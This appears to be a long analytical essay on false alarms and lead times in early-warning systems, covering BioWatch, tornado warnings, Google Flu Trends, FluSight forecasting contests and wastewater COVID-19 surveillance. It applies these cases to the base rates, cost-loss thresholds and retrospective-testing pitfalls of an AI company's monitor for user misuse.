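A single alarm can occupy many officials for hours. On 28 August 2008, the last day of the Democratic convention in Denver, a sampler outside the arena tested positive for tularemia. Barack Obama was due to speak to 80,000 people that evening. State officials spent six hours deciding whether to evacuate, hand out antibiotics or move the speech, and held a conference call with scores of people, including the White House and the Secret Service. Sending inspectors in protective suits to collect more samples might have started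 a panic. The officials concluded that the alarm was false.

Three years earlier, samplers on and near the National Mall in Washington had detected signs of tularemia after a weekend when tens of thousands of people were there. Federal agencies debated for days, and CDC scientists began alerting hospitals six days after the first results. Nobody fell ill. If the germ had been anthrax, Persse's three days would have passed before hospitals received any warning.

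As of 2012, state and local officials had never ordered an evacuation or given out medicine because of a BioWatch result. CDC officials had told White House aides that they would not rush drugs to a city until further sampling confirmed the finding. Ruling out a false alarm would therefore use up part of any lead time the samplers provided.

DHS reduced the alarms. In August 2011 the laboratories adopted a stricter cut-off for a positive result, and by December 2012 they had new tests that distinguish the tularemia germ from its relatives. No alarms followed in 2013 or 2014. GAO points out that the yearly numbers had swung widely before, so the drop may not be entirely due to the changes. A stricter cut-off also makes a test less sensitive. GAO found that DHS could not reliably say what size of attack the system would detect, and the system can't be tested by releasing anthrax in a city.

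A sampler that has no power also raises no false alarms. DHS OIG's *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021), an audit by the department's inspector general, found 906 occasions in 2018 and 2019 when samplers collected nothing because they had lost power. It also found that the system covered 22 states and tested for six of the 14 agents on the department's list of threats, at an average budget of $76 million a year. BioWatch is still running. DHS's April 2026 funding notice, *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, describes it as an early warning system in more than 30 metropolitan areas.

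### Whether people stop responding

Officials often worry that each false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next alarm. Jeffrey Stiefel, then BioWatch's chief administrator, said in 2005 that a city warned of an attack that turned out not to be real would no longer trust the system. *Syndromic Surveillance* makes the same claim without citing a study.

BioWatch seems to support them. "The only times it goes off, it's wrong," Ned Calonge, a former chief medical officer of Colorado's health department, told the Los Angeles Times. But an official who discounts an alarm after dozens of false ones is only estimating its predictive value from its record. It would be worrying if officials discounted the alarm more than its record justifies, but we can't tell whether that happened with BioWatch because no real attack has tested their response.

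Tornado warnings are a better test, since tornadoes do follow some of them. Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. They judged the effect of false alarms to be about as large as that of lead time, so a forecaster who gains minutes by warning more readily may not save any lives overall.

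Other researchers have found little or no effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether its residents took protective action, and residents believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. This result is hard to reconcile with the casualty figures, because surveys record what people say they did, while casualty figures show what happened but not why.

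The survey result may be less reassuring for misuse monitors than it looks. The residents didn't know the false-alarm rate, so it could hardly have reduced their trust. An analyst who clears alarms all day knows the monitor's rate very well, and is in much the same position as Colorado's health officials.

### Ten million accounts

Suppose an AI company has 10 million accounts, ten of which belong to people planning serious harm. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, far better than the 5% in the earlier invented example. It flags nine of the ten dangerous accounts and about 10,000 of the other 9,999,990. The predictive value is 9 in 10,009, or about 0.09%.

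In the earlier example, one alarm in four was real. Here the false-alarm rate is fifty times lower, but each alarm is about 270 times less likely to be real because dangerous accounts are much rarer. BioWatch had the same problem. By Garza's count, it produced one unwanted detection in about 190,000 tests, which is an excellent rate for a laboratory, but every alarm was still wrong.

For half of the company's alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only nine harmless accounts, fewer than one in a million. To demonstrate a rate that low, the company would need to run the monitor on about three million accounts it knew to be harmless without a single false alarm.

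### When an alarm is worth acting on

A predictive value of 0.09% may sound useless, but whether it is depends on what the company does next. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of acting on it, and L the loss that acting would avert if it is real. Acting always costs C, and on average it averts p × L. It therefore pays when pL > C, or

p > C / L

To illustrate the cost-loss rule, suppose that acting on a true case saves $1 million on average. The company can pay an analyst $100 to read the account's conversations, or spend $20,000 on a full intervention with investigators and warnings to possible victims.

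| Action | Cost | Pays when p is above | Average saving at p = 0.09% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | $100 | 0.01% | $900 |
| Intervention | $20,000 | 2% | $900 |

The alarm justifies the review but not the intervention, because intervening on all 10,009 alarms would cost the company $200 million and save $9 million.

The review can make the intervention worthwhile, though. If analysts clear 99% of the harmless accounts and wrongly clear one of the nine dangerous ones, 108 accounts remain, eight of them dangerous, and p rises to 7.4%. The company then spends about $1 million on reviews and $2.2 million on interventions, and saves $8 million.

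But if each review takes two hours and all the alarms arrive together, 100 analysts working 40-hour weeks need five weeks to get through them, and a dangerous account waits two and a half weeks on average. False alarms alone would then use up a monitor's two-week lead in most cases. Late action also prevents less harm. If it could save only $100,000, even the $100 review would be worthwhile only if p were at least 0.1%, so the alarm, whose p is lower, would no longer be worth reviewing.

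The rule also explains why a detector can suit one user and not another. Soldiers with similar air samplers put on masks and suits when the alarm sounds and take them off if it was false, so C is small and they can act on a very doubtful alarm. Stephen Reeves, the retired general whose staff developed the sampling technique, told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the army can tolerate occasional false alarms, but "You can't deal with that with the public."

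The weak point of the rule is L, the loss from an attack. If an attack would cost $10 billion, a $20,000 intervention is worth its cost when the probability of an attack is at least 0.0002%, so the company should intervene on all 10,009 of its alarms. This is the best argument for acting on weak signals of catastrophe. However, nobody can measure the loss from an attack that has never happened, and anyone free to choose L can justify acting on any alarm by making L large enough.

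### The people behind the false alarms

So far C has included only the company's spending. In the example, analysts also read the private conversations of some 10,000 harmless people, more than 1,100 for each dangerous account they find. New York's health department could do much of its checking without knowing who the patients were, and the hospitals that faxed their logs blacked out identifying details first, but an analyst has to read what a person wrote to know whether that person is planning a fraud.

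After the review, 100 harmless people are still under suspicion. Some may lose their accounts, and others might be questioned by the police, since OpenAI, for one, refers some users to them. Honest specialists are probably overrepresented in this group, because vaccine researchers ask about dangerous viruses and security testers ask how to break into networks. A lower threshold therefore cuts these specialists off first, and they may then move to a model that nobody monitors.

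The rule can take account of this. If H is the harm done to a person wrongly acted against, acting pays when pL > C + (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

p > (C + H) / (L + H)

Setting H at $50,000 raises the threshold for the intervention from 2% to 6.7%, which the reviewed accounts, at 7.4%, only just exceed. At $100,000 the threshold is 10.9%, and they fall below it. The wrongly accused user, not the company, bears H, so a company that calculates its threshold from only its own costs will set it too low.

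## Google Flu Trends, 2008–2015, and its later re-examination

The calculations above use fixed values for a monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but both can drift when users change their behaviour or the company changes the product. The best-documented example is Google Flu Trends. From November 2008, Google used people's searches to publish estimates of flu activity in the United States, and eventually in 29 countries. In its launch announcement, Google said the service "may provide an early-warning system for outbreaks of influenza" (quoted in BuzzFeed News, *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*).

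An AI misuse monitor has more in common with Google Flu Trends than with counts of emergency-room patients. Google monitored its own users on its own product, did not disclose the details of its method, and claimed a lead time of one to two weeks.

### How Google built it

The CDC receives weekly reports from nearly 3,000 clinics and doctors on the share of visits for influenza-like illness, which means a fever with a cough or sore throat. Google's engineers tried to estimate that share from searches. For each week since 2003, they counted how often Americans entered each of the 50 million most common queries, then divided each count by the total number of searches made in the same place.

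A computer then chose the queries, with no medical knowledge built in. It fitted each query by itself to the CDC figures in each of nine regions and scored it by how well it predicted weeks left out of the fit. The engineers added up the highest-scoring queries, tried different numbers of them, and found that the top 45 matched the CDC figures best. The final model had one input:

logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + ε

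Here I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match one of the 45 queries, α is a coefficient fitted once for all regions, and ε is the remaining error. The logit, or log-odds, of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Using the logit keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%.

The weak point is the number of candidate queries. The engineers had 50 million to match to 1,152 data points, from 128 weeks in nine regions. If one unrelated query in a million happened to rise and fall with the flu, 50 would have qualified, more than the model kept. The engineers tried to limit this problem by favouring queries that fitted all nine regions, but flu comes in winter in all nine, so queries about other winter activities could also fit, and "high school basketball" was among the 100 best. Investigators who search 20 indicators after an attack also risk chance matches,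 on a much smaller scale.

The engineers also kept back 42 weeks of data from 2007 and 2008 as a final test. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is a perfect match, but the test period was an ordinary flu winter like those the model had learned from.

### A faster reading of the present

The lead of one to two weeks came from the time the CDC needs to collect and publish its figures. The first figure for a week comes out on the following Friday, while Google could add up the week's searches within about a day. But Google's estimate for the first week of January was what researchers call a nowcast, meaning it described flu in that same week. The lead time was positive because Google counted it from the official report, much as the company in the payroll case could count six weeks' warning from the first news story.

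Knowing current flu levels a week sooner can still help a hospital decide how many nurses it needs, but how much it helps depends on what other data the hospital has. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of Google's estimates with clinic data for the whole country, the Mid-Atlantic states and New York City. Like Google's estimates, the city's emergency-room system had a lag of about one day, so Google had no lead over it. Olson and colleagues, some of whom worked for the city's health department, also found the city's system more accurate.

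### The wave it missed

In late April 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1 ("swine flu"), caused an outbreak in Queens, New York, and visits for flu-like illness rose sharply across much of the country. Google's national estimates stayed below the normal baseline from May to August. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency-room visits, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.4%. Nationally, Google's estimates included about 3% of the extra illness that clinics recorded.

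In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC looked for the cause of the 2009 underestimate in the model's search queries. Almost half of the search volume was for flu complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms. These searches had tracked flu closely in past winters, but in 2009 there were fewer of them than the number of flu patients would have suggested. The virus had also arrived in spring, and people may search differently when they fall ill in warm weather. Cook and colleagues add that the clinic figures may overstate the wave, because worried people with mild symptoms may have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks; this could hardly explain a tenfold gap in New York, however.

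Olson and colleagues used R² to measure how closely Google's weekly estimates followed the clinic data. R² is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. They calculated it separately for the weeks used to build each model and for later weeks. The updated model is the one Google launched in September 2009.

| Area | Original model, weeks used to build it | Original model, afterwards | Updated model, weeks used to build it | Updated model, afterwards |
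|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The original model's fit fell everywhere, and in New York it fell almost to zero. The pandemic accounts for most of the fall, because the national and regional fit stayed at 0.75 or better until the end of March 2009. The updated model's fit in New York improved after launch, so a drop is likely but not inevitable.

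R² can also be high when a monitor has failed. For the spring wave alone, Olson and colleagues found a national R² of 0.91. Google's estimates had risen and fallen at the same times as the clinics' figures, but by far too little for anyone to notice an epidemic. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The result also depends on which weeks are included. Cook and colleagues started a month earlier, left out two weeks of intense news coverage, and found a correlation of only 0.29 for the same wave.

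Google's engineers fitted the updated model to data that included the spring wave, using about 160 queries, most of them directly about flu. They then replaced the website's old estimates with the new model's estimates for the same weeks. The new estimates captured 94% of the extra illness nationally, compared with 3% for the live system. Anyone who downloaded the series after September 2009 would have concluded that Google Flu Trends had tracked the pandemic from the start.

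Cook and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 for the updated model in the spring wave, but the model had been built using data from that wave. The second wave, that autumn, was a much better test because most of it came after the updated model's launch. The correlation was 0.99, and the typical error was less than a third of the original model's. Cook and colleagues also concluded that both models had "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic, which is hard to accept because Google Flu Trends had missed the arrival of a new virus.

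### Eight weeks early

Olson and colleagues also compared start dates for each flu season. They estimated a normal level for each time of year and set a threshold at the upper limit of its usual range. The onset was the first of several consecutive weeks above the threshold. The table gives the national results for the updated model. Google calculated the model's estimates for the seasons up to 2008–09 retrospectively.

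| Season | Clinics cross the threshold | Google's estimates cross it |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | Week 44 | 3 weeks later |
| 2004–05 | Week 51 | Same week |
| 2005–06 | Week 49 | 2 weeks later |
| 2006–07 | Week 50 | 1 week later |
| 2007–08 | Week 52 | 3 weeks later |
| 2008–09 | Week 4 | Same week |
| 2010–11 | Week 50 | 1 week later |
| 2011–12 | Week 8 | 8 weeks earlier |
| 2012–13 | Week 47 | 8 weeks earlier |

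In the first seven seasons listed, the search-based estimates never crossed the threshold before the clinic data did. In 2010–11, Google's one-week delay would have eliminated most of its lead over the CDC's report. The system then appeared to give two months' warning in two consecutive seasons.

It did so because its estimates had become too high. Suppose the true share of visits for flu-like illness is 1.2% in week 0 and rises by 0.1 points a week, and the alarm threshold is 2%. The true share first exceeds the threshold in week 9, at 2.1%. A monitor whose estimates are 60% too high would show 2.08% in week 1, when the true share is 1.3%. It would raise the alarm eight weeks early without predicting anything. Inflated estimates have the same effect as a lower threshold, but because nobody chose to lower it, nobody expects the extra false alarms.

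The dates of the peaks help tell a false lead from a real one. If people searched for flu remedies weeks before they went to the doctor, Google's whole curve would move earlier, including the peak. In 2012–13 its estimates crossed the threshold eight weeks before the clinic data but peaked three weeks after them. They peaked at 10.6% of visits, against 6.1% in the clinics, and Google's estimate of the extra illness over the season was 2.7 times the clinics' figure. The crossing and the peak had also shifted in opposite directions in New York in autumn 2009, when Google's curve crossed the threshold a week late and peaked three weeks early.

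Even the date of the true peak is open to argument. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014) point out in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* that the 2012–13 peak in flu patients' share of visits fell in Christmas week, when people make fewer routine visits, which raises that share. The number of flu patients peaked two weeks later. By that measure, Google's peak was one week late instead of three.

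### Worse than last week's figure

After the 2012–13 flu season, David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and two colleagues examined Google's errors in an article in *Science*, which they summarised and extended in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. An overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next. A simple statistical check each Friday, when the new CDC figure came out, would have revealed this pattern.

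A simple model that used no Google data estimated the current level of flu by projecting forward from CDC figures at least two weeks old and adjusting for the time of year. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. A model that combined the two was off by only 0.23, so the searches did contain information that the old CDC figures lacked.

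Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried an even simpler rule, which predicts that this week's figure will equal the last one the CDC published. Over the whole life of the system, from the 2007 test data to August 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 points and Google's estimates by 0.38. The rule's prediction is also ready on the Friday of the week it covers, a day before Google's final estimate.

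A small average error doesn't make this rule an early warning system. Flu levels usually change slowly, so copying last week's figure gives a small average error, but the copy always crosses an epidemic threshold one week late. Still, if a monitor can't beat the rule, its developers have not yet shown that its data add anything, and Google had published no such comparison when it launched Flu Trends. An AI company could make the equivalent comparison by predicting that next month's fraud cases will look like last month's and checking how often its monitor improves on that prediction.

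### Changes to the search page

Google's engineers blamed the 2012–13 error on heavy news coverage of a severe flu season, which they argued had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted this, since the 2005–06 bird flu scare and the 2009 pandemic had also filled the news, and the 2009 model had performed adequately during both. The errors had also begun earlier than Google's explanation implied, as the estimate was already 65% too high in the first week of 2012. Few people had noticed because flu levels were low that winter, so the error was small in percentage points.

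Lazer and colleagues thought Google's changes to its search engine were a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches to users, and the run of overestimates began that August. In February 2012 it reported that it had begun listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from the flu, rose and fell with Google Flu Trends' errors. If a person with a cold clicked on a suggested search about flu, that search would have counted as a sign of flu.

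This evidence is circumstantial. The timing fits, but Google never published the queries in its model, so nobody outside the company could check whether the suggestions had led people to search for them more often. Olson and colleagues, who favoured the news explanation, also said that the secrecy made the cause hard to identify. Both explanations could be true, and either would make the estimates too high.

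Google had retrained its flu model only once a year, running it through each season without CDC data and evaluating it at the end, according to *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014), a post by one of the company's engineers. More than nine months after the mistaken peak, Google introduced a repaired model for 2013–14 that damped spikes in searches coinciding with news coverage. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were still too high in 23 of the first 31 weeks and that it overestimated the season's peak by about 30%. They also worried that damping news-driven spikes could hide a severe epidemic, which would be in the news as well.

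Researchers re-examining Google Flu Trends had trouble even establishing what Google had estimated in the past. A file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years actually contained the 2008 model's estimates. They could confirm this only because the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had saved a copy of the site from before the update. When they used the feedback form to ask Google, they got a message that nobody would answer.

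For the 2014–15 flu season, Google launched a model that took in CDC figures as the season went on. In August 2015 it closed the public site and announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would help disease-research institutions use the data to build their own models. Google told MobiHealthNews that the change did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

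### The defence

Google had said from the start that the system was not meant to replace official reports. Several researchers have since argued that the estimates were valuable if combined with them. Martin and colleagues used a correction with a single fitted number. It ignores the level of Google's estimate and uses only its change since the previous week:

new estimate = C × (1 + 0.65 × g)

Here C is the CDC's first figure for the previous week, and g is the relative change in Google's estimate since then. If the CDC's figure was 4% and Google's estimate rose from 6% to 7.5%, then g is 0.25 and the new estimate is about 4.65%. A steady overestimate cancels out because it affects both of Google's numbers by the same proportion.

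From October 2010 to July 2013, the squared errors of Google's national estimates totaled 177.4, compared with 17.0 for copying the CDC's first figure for the previous week and 12.1 for the corrected estimates. Martin and colleagues fitted the 0.65 to those same weeks, but data from before the 2012–13 season gave 0.66, so the formula could have prevented most of that season's error. However, they devised the formula after they knew how the system had failed. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* supports the general point with a continually refitted model, in which adding Google's estimates to past flu data cut the average error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data the model used.

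*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) is the most careful defence of the system. Earlier critics had mostly compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, but officials at the time had only the first, incomplete figures, which doctors' late reports can change for weeks or months. Kandula and Shaman used vintage data, meaning data as they stood on a past date, to measure how far both Google's estimates and the CDC's first figures were from the final ones. Studies of COVID-19 signals later used vintage data in the same way.

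Even on these terms, Google's average squared error was 2.5 times that of the first official figures, though the two were almost equal in one of the ten regions. Kandula and Shaman left 2012–13, when the ratio was 33, out of this average because it would dominate the other seasons. That is reasonable for describing a typical year, but anyone relying on a warning system would want to know about the worst year too. With all six seasons included, the ratio is about eight. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also repeated their comparison on first-release figures, and the copying rule still had a smaller average error than Google, at 0.27 points against 0.42.

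Kandula and Shaman then used a statistical model to correct Google's newest estimate each week. They refitted it weekly to past data on how the CDC's figures related to the CDC figures and Google estimates of the preceding weeks. The table gives average squared errors for 2010–11, 2011–12, 2013–14 and 2014–15.

| Estimate for a given week | When it is available | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
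| Google Flu Trends | End of the week | 0.382 |
| Forecast from earlier CDC figures alone | End of the week | 0.301 |
| Corrected Google Flu Trends | End of the week | 0.215 |
| CDC's first figure | Six days later | 0.135 |

The correction cut Google's error by 44%, but the results do not support Kandula and Shaman's claim that it made Google's estimates more accurate than the CDC's own first figures. They compare the corrected estimates with an error of 0.301, which is the error of a forecast made before the CDC's first figure came out. Averaged over five seasons, it is almost identical to the error they report elsewhere for a one-week-ahead forecast. The four seasonal errors in the paper for the CDC's first figures average about 0.135.

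The narrower claim of a six-day lead holds up, even if officials gave up some accuracy for it. At the end of a week, the corrected estimate was the best one available for that week, six days before the CDC published anything about it. Adding it to forecasts for the next four weeks cut their error by about 20%. The search data helped in ordinary seasons but did harm in 2012–13, when it was most misleading. The correction removed 89% of Google's error that season, but the remaining error was still larger than that of the forecast made without Google.

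Two members of Google's flu team co-wrote *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015), which added past flu levels to a rebuilt model. *Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) addresses searches driven by curiosity or fear. A pandemic produces a lot of illness and a lot of fear, so the team used the 2009 pandemic to identify groups of search terms that behave differently, then tested models on the ordinary flu seasons from 2010 to 2019. Models using a selected group of terms were more stable than models using all of them. The flu test is fairly convincing because the groups came from earlier data. For COVID-19, the team grouped the terms using the same period on which it tested the models, so information from later weeks could have affected the grouping.

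The underlying data have kept changing too. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) studied Google Trends, the public service that shows how often people search for a term. Google changed how it collects searches or assigns them a location in 2011, 2016 and 2022. Google Trends shows a zero when too few people search for a term, and the number of zeros in the team's data rose by 40% at the start of 2024. A model forecast flu hospitalisations less accurately with the raw search data than with no search data. After the team grouped similar terms and removed noise and long-term trends, the search data improved national forecasts by 58%. Google's searches evidently still contain a usable signal, but using it requires continued checks for changes in the data.

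### Monitors on a changing product

An AI company changes its product at least as often as Google changed its search page. Suppose the assistant in the payroll case starts ending its answers with suggestions, and offers a matching login page to anyone who asks for a company email. Many honest users accept. The monitor, which adds up weak signs, now counts two in accounts that used to show one. Fraudsters' accounts reach the threshold days earlier, which improves the measured lead time, but thousands of harmless accounts reach it too. With 10 million accounts, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would produce 10,000 more false alarms. A company that reported only the longer lead time would repeat the problem with Google's eight weeks. To find out what had happened, it would have to run the monitor on the same kinds of harmless accounts before and after the change.

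News stories can have a similar effect. After a widely reported poisoning, many people will ask a chatbot about the poison, and a monitor trained in quieter months will flag more users. A refitted monitor calls for the same caution as Google's website in 2009. If a company retrains its classifier on last year's attacks and reruns it on last year's logs, it will find early signs of most of them. Only the alarms the old version raised at the time can show how much warning it gave.

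The remedies that worked for flu are harder to use for misuse. Every correction described above relied on a new CDC figure each Friday. Google published estimates that were too high for most of two years, even though the CDC figure arrived within a week of each one. An AI company has no comparable count of its users' frauds and attacks. Some of its users also change their wording to avoid detection, which flu patients had no reason to do.

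## Retrospective and prospective tests of early warning, 2012–2023

Google's rebuilt flu model seemed to have tracked the spring wave of 2009 because engineers had fitted it to that wave. In 2012 two ecologists described a subtler way for a retrospective test to produce a false warning, which can happen even if researchers choose the warning sign in advance and never adjust it.

### Collapses that happened by chance

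Ecologists want to know when a lake, reef or fish stock is about to collapse. In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, so its measurements should swing more widely (rising variance) and each should look more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation). Experiments on whole lakes and reefs are difficult, so researchers have often looked for these signs in the records of systems that collapsed.

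In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) tested this approach on simulated populations that have a normal size but die out if they fall too far below it. Conditions stayed the same throughout, so no population was becoming more fragile, but random births and deaths still caused 266 collapses. The warning signs appeared before these collapses more often than expected by chance.

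A population can't collapse without first drifting far from its normal size. During the drift, the counts spread out and each one stays close to the last, which raises the two warning signs, variance and autocorrelation. Other populations drift in the same way and recover, but studies that look only at collapses leave them out.

The prosecutor's fallacy is named after a mistake in court, where a prosecutor treats the chance of finding the evidence if the defendant is innocent as the chance that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. Investigators who start from known frauds make a similar mistake, confusing sensitivity with predictive value, if they find that most of the fraudsters asked for a copy of a login page and conclude that most people who ask for one are fraudsters.

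Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with many copies of the same system avoid the problem, because the experimenter follows every copy, including those that survive. An AI company could do the same by listing every account that showed a warning sign in January and following them all until June.

Early warning methods can also miss a real transition. Boettiger (2012) cites work by Perretti and Munch in which ordinary noise hid the signs of a coming transition. In a 2013 sequel, Boettiger and Hastings argue that collapses caused by chance alone give no early warning. Similarly, if some users do harm on impulse, with no build-up in their conversations, better log analysis will not produce a lead time for them.

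### The flu forecasting contests

Flu researchers in the early 2010s had many models but little idea which ones worked. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, most teams published their results months or years after the season and used different targets and measures of success. The CDC therefore set up a contest, now called FluSight, for the 2013–14 season.

*Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* describes how teams submit forecasts for the whole country and its ten health regions each week from about the start of November to mid-May, as new figures arrive. This is a prospective test, because nobody knows the outcome when a forecast is submitted. All teams also have the same targets and scoring rule, so a team can't pick the measure on which its model happens to look good.

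*Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) evaluated the 14 models that 11 teams entered in the 2015–16 contest. Each forecast assigned probabilities to the possible outcomes and was scored on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A team that gave the actual outcome 50% one week and 10% the next would have an average skill of √(0.5 × 0.1), or about 22%. The teams were best at forecasting the height of the peak and the next few weeks. They were generally poor at forecasting the week the season would begin, the contest's closest equivalent to an early warning.

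Later contests used flu hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead and a different score. For a single range, such as one that should contain the true number 80% of the time, the penalty is

α × (width of the range) + 2 × (distance by which the true number falls outside it)

Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, which is 0.2 in this case. Suppose one team forecasts 100 to 200 admissions and another forecasts 50 to 250. If the true number is 150, the first team's penalty is 20 and the second's is 40. If it is 230, the first team's penalty rises to 80 while the second's stays at 40. The full score combines several ranges, and a team does best by stating its real uncertainty.

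The baseline carries the latest figure forward and estimates its uncertainty from past changes. It is a more careful version of the copying rule that had beaten Google Flu Trends. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) counted how many models outperformed this baseline.

| Season | Models evaluated | Models that beat the baseline | Rank of the combined forecast |
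|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 23 | 6 | 2nd |
| 2022–23 | 18 | 12 | 5th |

In 2021–22, the first of these seasons, about three-quarters of the models did worse than assuming that nothing would change. Specialists had designed them, and most had presumably looked good on past data. That season was unusual because it followed a winter with almost no flu. Results improved the following year, but misuse monitors will also face unusual years.

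Combining models has been more dependable. In the 2017–18 flu forecasting contest, four of the 22 teams pooled 21 models and weighted each by its accuracy in past seasons. The combination beat all 21 models and came second in the contest, according to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.*

Some researchers test a new model on a past forecasting contest, giving it only the data that was available each week. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* (Osthus, 2022) reports such a test for the 2018–19 season, in which Inferno would have come second. This is a much better test than an ordinary backtest, but it is weaker than entering the contest. Osthus took Inferno's design from Dante, the model that won that season, so the contest's result had already influenced the new model.

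### How far ahead is the sewage?

People infected with the COVID-19 virus shed it in their stool, and some never take a test, so early in the pandemic several teams began looking for the virus in sewage. One of the best-known studies came from New Haven, Connecticut, where a Yale team collected sludge every day from a treatment plant that serves about 200,000 people. Peccia, Zulli and colleagues (2020) called the sludge "a leading indicator" in the title of their preprint.

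The published version in *Nature Biotechnology* dropped that phrase from the title and gives a separate lead for each reference event. Peccia and colleagues estimated these leads with a model that relates each day's tests or admissions to sludge measurements from the surrounding days.

| Reference event | Lead of the sewage signal |
|---|---|
| Positive tests, by the day the patient gave the sample | 0–2 days |
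| Hospital admissions | 1–4 days |
| Positive tests, by the day officials reported them | 6–8 days |

The first and last rows refer to the same tests. Most of the lead in the last row is the time laboratories and officials took to process and report a test, as a Johns Hopkins review of the study also pointed out. Peccia and colleagues wrote that sludge was not a leading indicator when they counted tests by the date of the sample. News coverage used the longer figure. Medical Xpress (2020) reported a lead of about a week, and The New York Times' *Watching What We Flush Could Help* (2020) reported six to eight days.

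The comparison in the last row also favours sewage, because the study dated sewage by the day of sampling and tests by the day of reporting. The team froze its samples before analysing them, so New Haven could have had this lead only if a laboratory had measured the sludge and announced the result on the day of collection, a condition that Peccia and colleagues state.

Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021), in *Making waves*, found that many other studies had back-dated their sewage results in this way. They calculated the plausible lead when sewage and clinical tests both have to wait for a laboratory. Sewage takes hours to reach the plant, samples are often collected over 24 hours, and analysis takes more time, so a result is typically available one to three days after the virus leaves the body.

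Bibby and colleagues assume that the virus first appears in stool between two days before a patient's symptoms start and three days after. They also assume that the patient takes a test when symptoms start and gets the result within three days.

| | Virus enters sewage | Sewage result | Test result | Lead of sewage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case for sewage | Day −2 | Day −1 | Day 3 | 4 days |
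| Worst case for sewage | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 0 | −6 days |

Where testing is quick and easy to get, sewage could therefore be anywhere from four days ahead to six days behind. The result depends on when people start to shed the virus, which is uncertain. The New York Times described a study in which researchers inferred that people may shed very large amounts before they have symptoms, but the direct evidence that Bibby and colleagues collected suggests otherwise. In two experiments on infected monkeys, the virus appeared in stool before fever in only two of 12 animals, by about a day. In a study of hospital patients, the first positive stool samples came three days after the patients had sought care.

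Sewage has a bigger advantage where tests are scarce or slow, or where many infected people have no symptoms and never get tested. New Haven was such a place in spring 2020. If we subtract one to three days for laboratory work from the 6–8 days, sewage there could still have had a useful lead of three to seven days over the official reports. That lead would not apply in a city where people get their results the same evening.

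This is probably one reason published leads vary so much. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* reports a range of about one to 28 days in the literature. Other studies measure the lead between peaks. In *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy*, the virus in sewage peaked an average of 5.2 days before reported cases. But an official can't recognise a peak until the numbers have started to fall, and by then it is too late to warn people about that wave.

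Norway ran a pilot wastewater surveillance system from June 2022 to March 2023, so there is a record of what officials said at the time. In two weeks of September 2022, the national COVID-19 report described the trend as flat or slightly falling, while the sewage report showed a slight rise. A new wave followed. *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* reports that the sewage data gave the earlier warning, but that the weekly figures also fluctuated when no wave was coming. Staff could not tell at the time whether a rise was real. One correct warning recorded at the time is better evidence than a much longer lead calculated afterwards, although it covers only one wave.

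### Searches, tweets and thermometers

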